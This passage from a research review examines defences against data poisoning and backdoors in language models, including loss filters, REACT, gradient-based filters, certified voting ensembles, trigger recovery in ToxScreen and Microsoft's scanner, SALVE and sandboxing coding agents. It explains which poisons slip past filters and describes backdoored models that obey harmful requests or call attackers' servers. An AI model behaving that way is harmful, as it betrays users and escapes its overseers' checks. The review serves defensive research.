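| Two epochs | 6.3% |
| Six epochs | 53.2% |

Before fine-tuning, the model can't yet do the tasks, so its loss is high on clean and poisoned examples alike. After two epochs it has learned the tasks but not the trigger, so the false labels give the poisoned examples a higher loss. After six epochs it has learned the trigger too, and their loss falls. In the word-counting classifier, the scathing review's loss likewise drops to 0.13, where the warm review started, once the trigger's weight reaches 4. Once a model has learned the trigger, the filter does slightly worse than deleting examples at random. Wan and colleagues could compare checkpoints because they knew which examples they had poisoned,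 but a developer would have to guess which checkpoint to use.

Some defences rely on the opposite signal. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) notes that the loss on poisoned examples often falls faster than on clean ones early in training. It describes Anti-Backdoor Learning, which isolates the examples with suspiciously low loss in the first epochs and later makes the model unlearn them. Both patterns can occur, because a model probably learns a conspicuous trigger that appears in many examples very quickly, but a name scattered thinly over five datasets slowly. A developer who doesn't know the attack therefore doesn't know whether to remove the examples with the highest loss or the lowest, and the wrong choice would discard clean data and keep the poison.

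### Limiting how much the model learns

In the same experiments, accuracy on ordinary inputs rose much faster than the attack's success rate. A developer can exploit this gap without identifying any poisoned examples, by stopping training early or by making each training step smaller. Wan and colleagues tried both:

| Defence | Misclassification with the trigger | Drop in ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
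| None (ten epochs) | 92.8% | – |
| Discard the 6.3% of data with the highest loss | 35.2% | 3.0% |
| Stop after two epochs | 21.4% | 4.5% |
| Ten epochs at a tenth of the learning rate | 29.9% | 8.0% |

Stopping early did better than the lower learning rate on both measures. It also reduced misclassification more than the filter did, but it lowered accuracy somewhat more.

It is hard to know in advance when to stop training. Most of the rise in misclassification came between the third and sixth epochs, and larger models reached a given rate in fewer epochs, so a schedule that protects a small model might be too long for a large one. Stopping early also lowers accuracy on every run, including the many in which nobody has poisoned the data. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that choosing when to stop is a judgement call, because the victim won't know that an attack is under way.

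### Retraining against a known trigger

You et al. propose REACT, a defence for a later stage, when a developer has discovered an attack and collected some of the inputs that trigger it. The developer writes new examples in the same style as the poison, gives them correct labels that differ from the attacker's target, and retrains the model with these added. If the trigger is a Biblical style and the target is "positive", the developer adds negative reviews in Biblical style, labelled negative. The poison stays in the training set, but the style no longer predicts the label.

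They compared REACT with five existing defences. Two of these filter the training data. BKI removes examples containing words that have an unusually large effect on the model's internal state, and CUBE groups examples by the model's internal representations of them and removes the outliers. The other three check inputs to the finished model. ONION deletes words that make a text less predictable, while RAP and STRIP alter an input and check whether the model's prediction is suspiciously stable.

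The attacker chose the poisoned examples with the ranking method described earlier, at a poison rate of 1%, and REACT used four new examples for every five poisoned ones. These are the attack success rates (ASRs) for the Biblical style written by GPT-3.5, averaged over three random seeds:

| Defence | Film reviews (SST-2) | Abusive tweets (HSOL) | Hate speech (ToxiGen) | News (AG News) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
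| None | 96.7% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| BKI | 55.6% | 100% | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| CUBE | 55.5% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 17.6% |
| ONION | 97.6% | 100% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| RAP | 95.1% | 100% | 98.3% | 100% |
| STRIP | 96.1% | 100% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| REACT | 50.7% | 4.8% | 25.8% | 37.7% |

The existing defences were mostly ineffective. Methods that search for unusual words find little when the trigger is the style of a whole sentence. Many defences look for mismatches between text and label, which correctly labelled poisoned examples don't have.

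CUBE's success on news articles is an exception, and it contradicts the paper's statement that REACT outperformed every other defence on all the datasets. CUBE probably succeeded there because AG News contained more poisoned examples. One per cent of AG News is 1,080 articles, which may be enough to form a separate cluster, whereas the other three datasets held only 58 to 72 poisoned texts each.

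REACT's results varied widely. The success rate of an inserted-sentence trigger on abusive tweets fell from 99.3% to 17.8%, but a trigger based on sentence structure still worked on 70.6% of the hate-speech inputs. REACT caused no noticeable loss of accuracy on ordinary text. For two triggers not included in the table above, the comparisons are unreliable because the figures for all five rival defences on abusive tweets are identical to those on film reviews, which must be a copying error. REACT also had an advantage, since only it starts with knowledge of the trigger. The results are therefore evidence about cleaning up after an attack, and a developer still needs another way to discover the attack.

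### Outliers among the gradients

Newer filters try to detect poisoned examples from how each one would change the model. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024) introduced GraCeFul, which computes a gradient for every training example, converts the gradients to a frequency representation and clusters them. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores each example individually instead of clustering.

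GradSentry uses the gradient on the model's output layer, which turns the internal state into probabilities for the next token. This gradient is a large matrix, and a standard decomposition splits it into independent directions with strengths $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$, called singular values. The score measures how evenly the gradient is spread over the $k=16$ strongest directions:

$$\bar H=-\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}p_j\log p_j,\qquad p_j=\frac{\sigma_j}{\sigma_1+\dots+\sigma_k}$$

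The score is near 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all sixteen are equally strong. Zhao and colleagues argue that a clean example mostly reinforces what the model has already learned, along a few directions, while a poisoned one must also train the model to link the trigger to the response, which spreads its gradient out. If the distribution of scores has two peaks, the filter discards every example that scores above the low point between them. Otherwise it uses a fixed threshold.

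The researchers tested the filters on Llama 2 7B with four question-answering datasets and four types of trigger, at a poison rate of 10%. Without a defence, the ASR ranged from 50% to 99.5%. The third column below follows from the paper's figures for recall and F1, two standard measures of a classifier's accuracy:

| Filter | Share of the poison removed | Clean examples among those removed | ASR after filtering |
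|---|---|---|---|
| CUBE | 98–100% | 45–81% | 0% |
| GraCeFul | 89–100% | about 0% | 0–0.3% |
| GradSentry | 100% | 0.2–47% | 0% |

All three filters defeated the attacks almost completely. On one dataset, GraCeFul discarded essentially no clean data and missed about a tenth of the poisoned examples, yet the attack success rate was still zero. Zhao and colleagues stress that GradSentry removed every poisoned example, since a few left in the data might preserve the backdoor, but their own results don't show this happening. GradSentry has a clearer advantage at unusual poison rates. It removed all the poisoned examples at every rate from 1% to 90%, while the clustering filters became unreliable once poisoned examples were the majority. GradSentry takes only 20 to 50 milliseconds per example.

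Low poisoning rates matter more than high ones because few outsiders can supply most of a dataset. At rates of 5% or less, about three in ten of the examples GradSentry removed were clean, which is a tolerable loss. But the lowest rate tested was 1%, and Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo at a rate below 0.1%, with fewer than 100 poisoned examples among 100,000.

The poison in these tests may have been unusually easy to spot. Every attack had the same target, a fixed phrase inviting the user to click on a malicious link, and the datasets consist largely of questions with short factual answers. The gradient on the output layer is a sum with one term for each token of the answer. Each term combines the model's error on that token with its internal state and adds at most one direction, so a longer answer can have a gradient that spans more directions even if it isn't poisoned.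 The main tests therefore can't separate the effect of the poison from the effect of the extra words. The filter might flag far more clean answers in ordinary instruction data, where they often run to several paragraphs. A fair test would use clean and poisoned answers of similar length.

### Tracing bad behaviour to its source

Influence scores, which attackers use to choose poisoned examples, can in principle also help a developer find them. The developer takes an output the model should not have produced and ranks the training examples by how much each contributed to it.

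In practice, influence scores are as unreliable for defence as they were for attack. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on data with backdoors and checked whether the top-ranked example contained the trigger that had caused the output. Three influence methods were right 72% to 82% of the time with one trigger in the data, but only 16% to 43% of the time with five. Li and colleagues blame errors in approximating the curvature matrix and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged. More fundamentally, they argue that a large change in a model's weights need not mean a large change in its behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the data.

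A simpler method did much better. It compares the model's internal representation of the bad output with its representation of each training example, and it picked an example with the right trigger in 96% to 100% of cases. It was less reliable at finding all the harmful examples. In a related test, 20 harmful examples made up 8% of the fine-tuning data. The closest match was harmful at least 96% of the time, but the 20 closest matches included only about ten of the harmful examples for Llama and three for Mistral. Deleting those 20 matches would have left at least half of the harmful data in place.

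*f-INE* (2025) tries to improve the scores by accounting for randomness in training. The researchers added instructions that biased a model against Joe Biden to LIMA, an instruction dataset, and ranked all the data by influence on the model's answers about him. The top fifth of the ranking held just over 60% of the poisoned instructions, compared with 44% for LESS, the gradient-based method that developers use to choose good training data. Discarding that fifth would still leave nearly 40% of the poisoned instructions in the dataset. All these methods need an example of the bad behaviour, or at least a suspected topic. They can therefore help investigate an incident, but they can't screen a new dataset for unknown backdoors.

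### Poison that leaves less to find

Wan and colleagues tested their loss filter only on dirty-label examples, which are the easiest case because nearly all have a high loss. Clean-label examples usually have a lower loss because their labels are correct, but an attacker who selects difficult ones raises it, so the filter might still catch some. However, ordinary datasets also contain ambiguous texts and labelling mistakes, which have high losses too. BKI and CUBE failed against most clean-label attacks, which suggests that the problem is serious.

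Selection by trial runs weakens the argument further, because an attacker who uses SAILS keeps the sets that work best when measured, and this need not raise the loss on any single example. The target behaviour may still make the poison detectable, since a model would probably assign a high loss to a refusal of a harmless request. With only two to nine poisoned examples, though, a clustering filter would have very few examples to group. Muhamed and colleagues did not test their selected sets against filters, so it is unknown how well the sets would evade them.

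Inspecting a dataset in isolation can miss poisoning because, through homeopathic learning, data that seems harmless alone can plant a trigger after a developer mixes it with other data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report that one poison survived all eleven data-level defences they tried, although some of the same defences stopped standard attacks. They recommend auditing trained models as well.

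### Guarantees that do not require finding the poison

A certified defence leaves the poison in the data and instead proves a limit on the damage. The usual method divides the training data into separate parts, called shards, and trains one model on each. The models then vote on every output. One poisoned example belongs to only one shard, so it can corrupt at most one vote. If the leading answer has $V_1$ votes and the runner-up has $V_2$, then changing $k$ training examples can't change the result as long as

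$$V_1-V_2\ge 2k+1$$

because each corrupted model can take one vote from the leader and give it to the runner-up. The proof assumes that a single poisoned example gives the attacker complete control of a shard's model. Careful selection therefore gains the attacker nothing against the guarantee, which depends only on the number of poisoned examples.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends this method from classifiers to models that write text. It distinguishes stability, which means that no poison of a given size can change the output, from validity, which means that no such poison can produce a particular harmful output. Validity is often easier to guarantee. Suppose 20 models vote on which tool an agent should use, with 12 votes for tool A, 8 for tool B and none for tool C. Corrupting two models could produce a tie between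 A and B, so the choice of A is stable against only one poisoned example. The attacker would have to corrupt seven models to tie C with the leader, so the guarantee against C holds for up to six poisoned examples.

Text is more complicated because each token affects everything after it. In the strictest version, the models vote on one token at a time, and the guarantee for a passage is the weakest guarantee among its tokens.

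In the largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples of tool use among 500 copies of a one-billion-parameter model. For the median test request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent produce a different valid tool call. That is almost the maximum that 500 voting models can guarantee. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, against 40% for the original model without fine-tuning. This comparison doesn't show how much splitting the data reduced accuracy. Measuring that would require a single model trained on all 50,000 examples.

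The main practical obstacle is speed. On one GPU, a response took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, because 500 models had to run one after another. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but multiply the hardware needed. Fine-tuning only the last three layers of each model made the system about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median guarantee fell to 163 examples.

The guarantees were much weaker for preference training, where the researchers used only 20 shards and so could not protect against more than about nine poisoned pairs. With nine poisoned pairs, simple voting guaranteed that the first token would stay the same for only 10% to 46% of prompts, depending on the model. A guarantee against one specific harmful first token held for 26% to 55% of prompts. The paper also reports validity above 90% with nine poisoned pairs, but that figure comes from a collective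 guarantee over a batch of 100 prompts. The collective guarantee limits how many prompts in the batch an attacker can affect at once, but does not show which ones are safe. The selective attack on preference data by Pathmanathan and colleagues used about 212 pairs, far more than any of these guarantees cover.

Voting can still help where the proof no longer applies. Ghitu and Wicker used an attack from *PoisonBench* to tamper with 10% of a preference dataset so that models would bring up a chosen subject, such as Tesla or immigration. At that rate, every shard almost certainly contains poison. At the more random of two sampling settings, the attack's average success rate across three models and four subjects fell from 25% for a single model to 2% for the ensemble. Perhaps each model in the ensemble saw too few poisoned pairs to learn the behaviour well, or the models that learned it rarely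 introduced the subject at the same point in an answer.

Other certificates cover narrower cases. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) considers an attacker who adapts as a model keeps learning from user feedback, but its worst-case bounds are practical to compute only for simple problems such as estimating an average or training a linear classifier. *Tuning without Peeking* (2025) proves a bound for one method of adjusting a language model to user preferences. The number of preferences an attacker must control in each round grows with the square root of the number of users. With four times as many users, the attacker would need twice as many preferences, but half as large a share of the total.

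None of these results solves the problem of hidden triggers, which Ghitu and Wicker list among the open challenges. Each of their certificates applies to a single input, so even if a developer computes a strong guarantee for every request in an ordinary test set, those guarantees don't extend to a request containing a trigger the developer hasn't thought to try.

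## Testing the trained model for a backdoor

A company that downloads a finished model usually doesn't receive the training data, so it can't filter it and can only test the model. In a blog post on protecting AI systems from tampering, Banerjee warns that poisoned examples can change a model's outputs without leaving obvious signs. Ordinary test results look normal because the tests rarely contain the trigger, and the company may not know whether a trigger exists.

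Detecting a backdoor means establishing that the model has one, recovering the trigger means finding the input that activates the backdoor, and removing the backdoor means changing the model so that the trigger stops working. A defender can sometimes do one of these without the others. For example, a company that detects a backdoor can switch to another model without learning the trigger, and later training on clean data sometimes removes a backdoor that nobody has noticed.

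### Eight hundred backdoored models

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models to test whether a defender could recover the trigger from the model alone. They fine-tuned six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, mostly on data that was 10% poisoned. The backdoors had four target behaviours: complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful prompts "safe", answering in a strongly negative tone, and speaking negatively of one named person.

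Their defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean version of the model. In an accompanying forum post, Hughes and colleagues argue that knowing the behaviour is essential, because a search for every input that sharply changes a model's behaviour would turn up many harmless ones. For example, any model will switch to Spanish when told to, which works much like a backdoor. The assumption suits an auditor with a specific worry, but it would not help with the shopping agent that bought one brand of sneakers unless somebody had thought to test for that.

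Some of the backdoors barely worked. The strongest negative-tone backdoor succeeded on 83% of triggered inputs in the smallest model, but on only 5% in OLMo 3 7B and 8% in Llama 3.3 70B. When a backdoor is this weak, a search may fail only because there is little to find.

### Why gradient search found the wrong strings

One way to look for a trigger is to search with the model's gradients. The method starts with arbitrary tokens attached to a request and repeatedly replaces them, using gradients to choose replacements that make the unwanted answer more likely. Researchers developed it to find jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a safety-trained model to comply with harmful requests.

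The search found more jailbreaks on the backdoored models. Hughes and colleagues tried three versions of it, and none recovered a planted trigger. The search looks for any string that produces the behaviour, and the attacker's trigger is only one of many. The version that also pushed the model's internal state away from the pattern that accompanies refusals produced stronger jailbreaks.

### Trying tokens one at a time

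A cruder method did better. The researchers added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, inserted each candidate into about 150 test prompts, and ranked the candidates by attack success rate (ASR). The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of the 28 combinations of model, trigger and target behaviour, and in the top three in 17. On Llama 3.1 8B, a trigger for complying with harmful requests ranked first with an ASR of 97%.

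The method works when the trigger's effect stands out from everything else on the list, which it often didn't. With one backdoored version of Qwen3 4B, 97% of the random tokens also made the model label harmful prompts "safe", so the trigger's first place was uninformative. Another trigger in the same model ranked 345th. The abstract's claim that the look-up recovers the trigger "wherever the backdoor is effective" is too strong. In OLMo 3 7B, the strongest backdoor for mislabelling prompts worked every time, but a trigger for that behaviour ranked 23rd. These two figures may come from different versions of the attack.

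The researchers also made the defender's task easier by including the trigger on the list and inserting every candidate at the position where the trigger had appeared in training. The results therefore show whether a defender can recognize a trigger after trying it, which is easier than finding one. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a random list of 24,000 would include a given single-token trigger less than a fifth of the time. Testing the whole vocabulary is feasible and would take about five times as many tests. Testing every pair of tokens would involve about 16 billion candidates, and most phrases are longer than two tokens.

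| Trigger | Example in ToxScreen | Could a list of single tokens find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Token | "pls" | Yes, if its effect stands out |
| Phrase | "the year is 2027" | Only if one token of it is enough |
| Concept | Various names for Joe Biden | Perhaps, through a related name |
| Style | Requests in Gen Z slang | Unlikely, because no single token makes a style |
| Topic | Questions about Elon Musk | Only if the defender suspects that topic |

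The third row understates a defender's chances. The researchers trained models on names such as "President Biden" and tested them with "Joe Biden", which never appeared in the training data. In Llama 3.1 8B, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set off the backdoor, with an ASR of up to 97%. The model had learned something like "prominent American politician", so a defender could find the backdoor without guessing the exact name. The Musk backdoor is different because its target behaviour is negativity about Musk. A defender who knows the behaviour already knows the trigger, and one who doesn't has little to search for.

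To tell triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues also measured how each candidate changes the workings of a refusal. Let $B$ be the strength of the refusal pattern in the model's internal state, $\theta$ the weights of its last few layers and $x$ the input. Their score compares an input containing candidate $c$ with the same input without it:

$$\rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)},\qquad \sigma_1(x)=\left\lVert\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}\right\rVert$$

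The quantity $\sigma_1$ is large when small changes to the input strongly alter how $B$ depends on the weights. The researchers reasoned that a jailbreak weakens the refusal, whereas a trigger bypasses the weights that produce it, so a trigger should make $\sigma_1$ fall sharply. Among candidates with an ASR of at least 30%, keeping only those with $\rho\le 0.80$ removed most of the false positives and kept nearly all the planted triggers. According to the forum post, combining this score with the refusal measure recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for gradient search. The cut-off for $\rho$ needs testing on new models, because the paper's method section sets it at 0.70 but its results use 0.80.

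### Searching without knowing the behaviour

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, and the scanner uses this to search for the trigger. It prompts the model with the special tokens that normally mark the parts of a conversation, which can make the model reproduce fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner then extracts suspicious strings and ranks them by their effects on the model. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, and it makes the output much more predictable if the attacker wants one fixed response.

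A defender using the scanner does not need to know the behaviour, but must assume something about its form. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best for fixed responses. An agent that writes varied insecure code is harder to catch. Hughes and colleagues add that the method assumes a single fixed phrase at the start of every poisoned prompt. AI News reports that the researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models. Microsoft calls it effective, with a low false-positive rate, but its announcement gives no figures for either.

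Microsoft also found that part of a trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor, and that in some models a single token is enough. In those models, at least, trigger phrases are easier to find than the count of 16 billion pairs suggests.

Neither study reports choosing its poisoned examples for strength. Two to nine well-selected examples can plant a backdoor, whereas the ToxScreen models typically learned theirs from hundreds. It is unknown whether so few examples leave the same traces.

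### Indirect signs and blind removal

A defender who can't find the trigger may still notice side effects of the backdoor, such as the shift in TruthfulQA scores mentioned earlier. In ToxScreen, backdoors that disabled refusals lowered the score, and those that changed the model's tone raised it. Hughes and colleagues recommend watching for such shifts, but they measured them against a clean model fine-tuned on the same data without the poison, and the defender they describe doesn't have such a model.

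They also suggest treating a model as suspect if many random tokens can jailbreak it. That is sensible advice for deciding whether to deploy the model, since it is unsafe anyway, but it doesn't show that the model was attacked, because careless training could cause the same weakness.

Developers can also try to remove any backdoor without first looking for it. Hughes and colleagues tested pruning, which deletes parts of the network, on the theory that a backdoor occupies fewer components than general knowledge does. Deleting half of the attention heads, the components that relate tokens to one another, cut the ASR of the backdoors against refusal from about 21% to 10%. It also lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about a quarter. For the backdoors that changed the tone, pruning half of the components lowered the ASR from 46% to about 26%, with a similar loss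 of knowledge. Few developers would accept that much loss for a partial fix. Pruning 90% raised the ASR of the tone backdoors to between 61% and 81%, but the models were then guessing on MMLU, and the judge may have been misreading broken text as negative.

### Recovering a hidden instruction from the data

None of these tests would find a trait planted through logit-linear selection. This method keeps the genuine preference pairs that agree with a hidden instruction, so the data contains no trigger and no false text. Hu, Koyejo and Potts developed SALVE for this kind of problem. SALVE needs the dataset as well as a model, so it suits a developer checking data before training better than an auditor with only the finished model.

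SALVE searches for the instruction that would best explain the data. Suppose a teacher model wrote the responses $y$ to prompts $x$ under a hidden instruction $s^*$. The average loss of the same model under some other instruction $s$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(y\mid x,s)\big]=\text{constant}+\mathbb{E}_x\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,s)\big)$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero if they match and positive otherwise, so no instruction can fit better than the true one. This holds exactly only with unlimited, unfiltered data. For selected preference pairs, the researchers prove a similar result only for a variant that uses the selection scores as graded labels and keeps every pair.

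SALVE cannot try every possible instruction, so it first optimises a "soft prompt", a sequence of numerical vectors that replaces the system prompt, while keeping the model's weights fixed. It then has the model put this prompt into words. Because the model's answers are unreliable, SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time and keeps the versions that best fit a sample of the data.

The researchers first tested SALVE on number sequences written by teachers with a favourite animal. It identified the animal in 18 of 20 runs. Seven search methods that didn't ask the model to verbalise a soft prompt never identified it. One of these was the gradient search that failed in ToxScreen. SALVE also recovered the preference from datasets that had failed to pass it on to a student model. Changing how the students trained, for instance by updating only the numerical representations of their input tokens,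 could then make the preference appear, so a dataset that doesn't affect one model may still affect another.

For the preference data, the researchers ran SALVE three times on each of five models, using pairs selected for sycophancy or hostility to humans. They repeated this with randomly selected pairs as a control. One language model read each recovered instruction and made five guesses about how training might have changed the model's behaviour, and another checked whether any guess was right. For almost all the models, at least one run on the selected pairs gave an instruction that scored well. Instructions from the random pairs were nearly always generic and scored close to zero. The control matters because five guesses might include "sycophantic" by luck.

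The instructions can contain invented details. One recovered from the sycophancy data combines an order to compliment people with a claim that the model is "very judgmental about carbs". A developer would have to decide which parts to take seriously without knowing the answer in advance. Hu, Koyejo and Potts also warn that a single instruction may capture only a dataset's most prominent effect. This is a serious limit for ordinary backdoors, because if nine examples in a thousand are poisoned, an instruction that explains them perfectly hardly improves the fit to the whole dataset. The preference experiments involved no triggers, and every pair in the selected datasets had been chosen for the trait.

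### Limiting what a backdoor can do

Some advice aims to contain the damage from backdoors that tests miss. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved versions of a model) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) gives recommendations on a related attack, Lazarus, in which an intruder edits the weights directly. It reports that the attack worked by changing fewer than ten neurons.

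*Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarises the recommendations. Developers should compare every checkpoint with its declared base model, before deployment and after each update, and verify that nobody has altered the checkpoint. Agents should have only the permissions they need, run the code they generate in an isolated sandbox and have restricted access to outside networks, and a person should approve risky actions.

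The advice on checking weights doesn't apply well to poisoned data. Lazarus makes large changes to a few weight vectors, which stand out because legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly. Fine-tuning on poisoned data probably changes them broadly too. Proof that a checkpoint came unaltered from its developer also wouldn't help if the developer had unknowingly trained on poisoned data. The equivalent precaution for data is to record where each dataset came from and what anyone has removed from it. A developer who compared a "ready-made" preference dataset with the original collection could see that most of the pairs were missing, even though the remaining pairs contained nothing false.

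The limits on agents apply no matter how the backdoor got into the model. A sandbox without network access would stop an agent from downloading an attacker's program or sending a user's question to an outside server. It would not stop a model from giving biased answers or mislabeling abuse. Microsoft's recommended limits are reasonable precautions, but Pogorelec reports no measurement of how much harm they would prevent. By contrast, the finding that AI agents can spot suspicious edits to weights comes from an experiment.

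### What a negative test establishes

A negative result is quite informative when the test is for a specific trigger. If a defender adds a suspected trigger to 150 varied prompts and the unwanted behaviour never appears, its rate on prompts like those is probably below 2%. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of never seeing the behaviour in $N$ independent tests is $(1-p)^N$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/N$, or 2% for 150 prompts.

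The same calculation shows that a general test provides little evidence about an unknown trigger. Suppose a natural trigger, such as a company's name in a file path, appears in one request in 100,000. A test of 10,000 ordinary requests would miss it about 90% of the time, but a service handling a million requests a day would receive it about ten times. If the trigger is a secret string that only the attacker uses, even millions of ordinary requests provide no evidence about it.

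The test must also match the conditions of use. *Kerkoporta* (2026), a paper on coding agents, recommends testing a checkpoint in the agent set-up where it will run, because a backdoor may work in only one set-up. A result also applies only to the version tested. The models that Lai and colleagues poisoned called the attacker's server at most 0.2% of the time before reinforcement learning made the behaviour common. At a rate of 0.2%, a test with 150 prompts would have missed the behaviour about three times in four.
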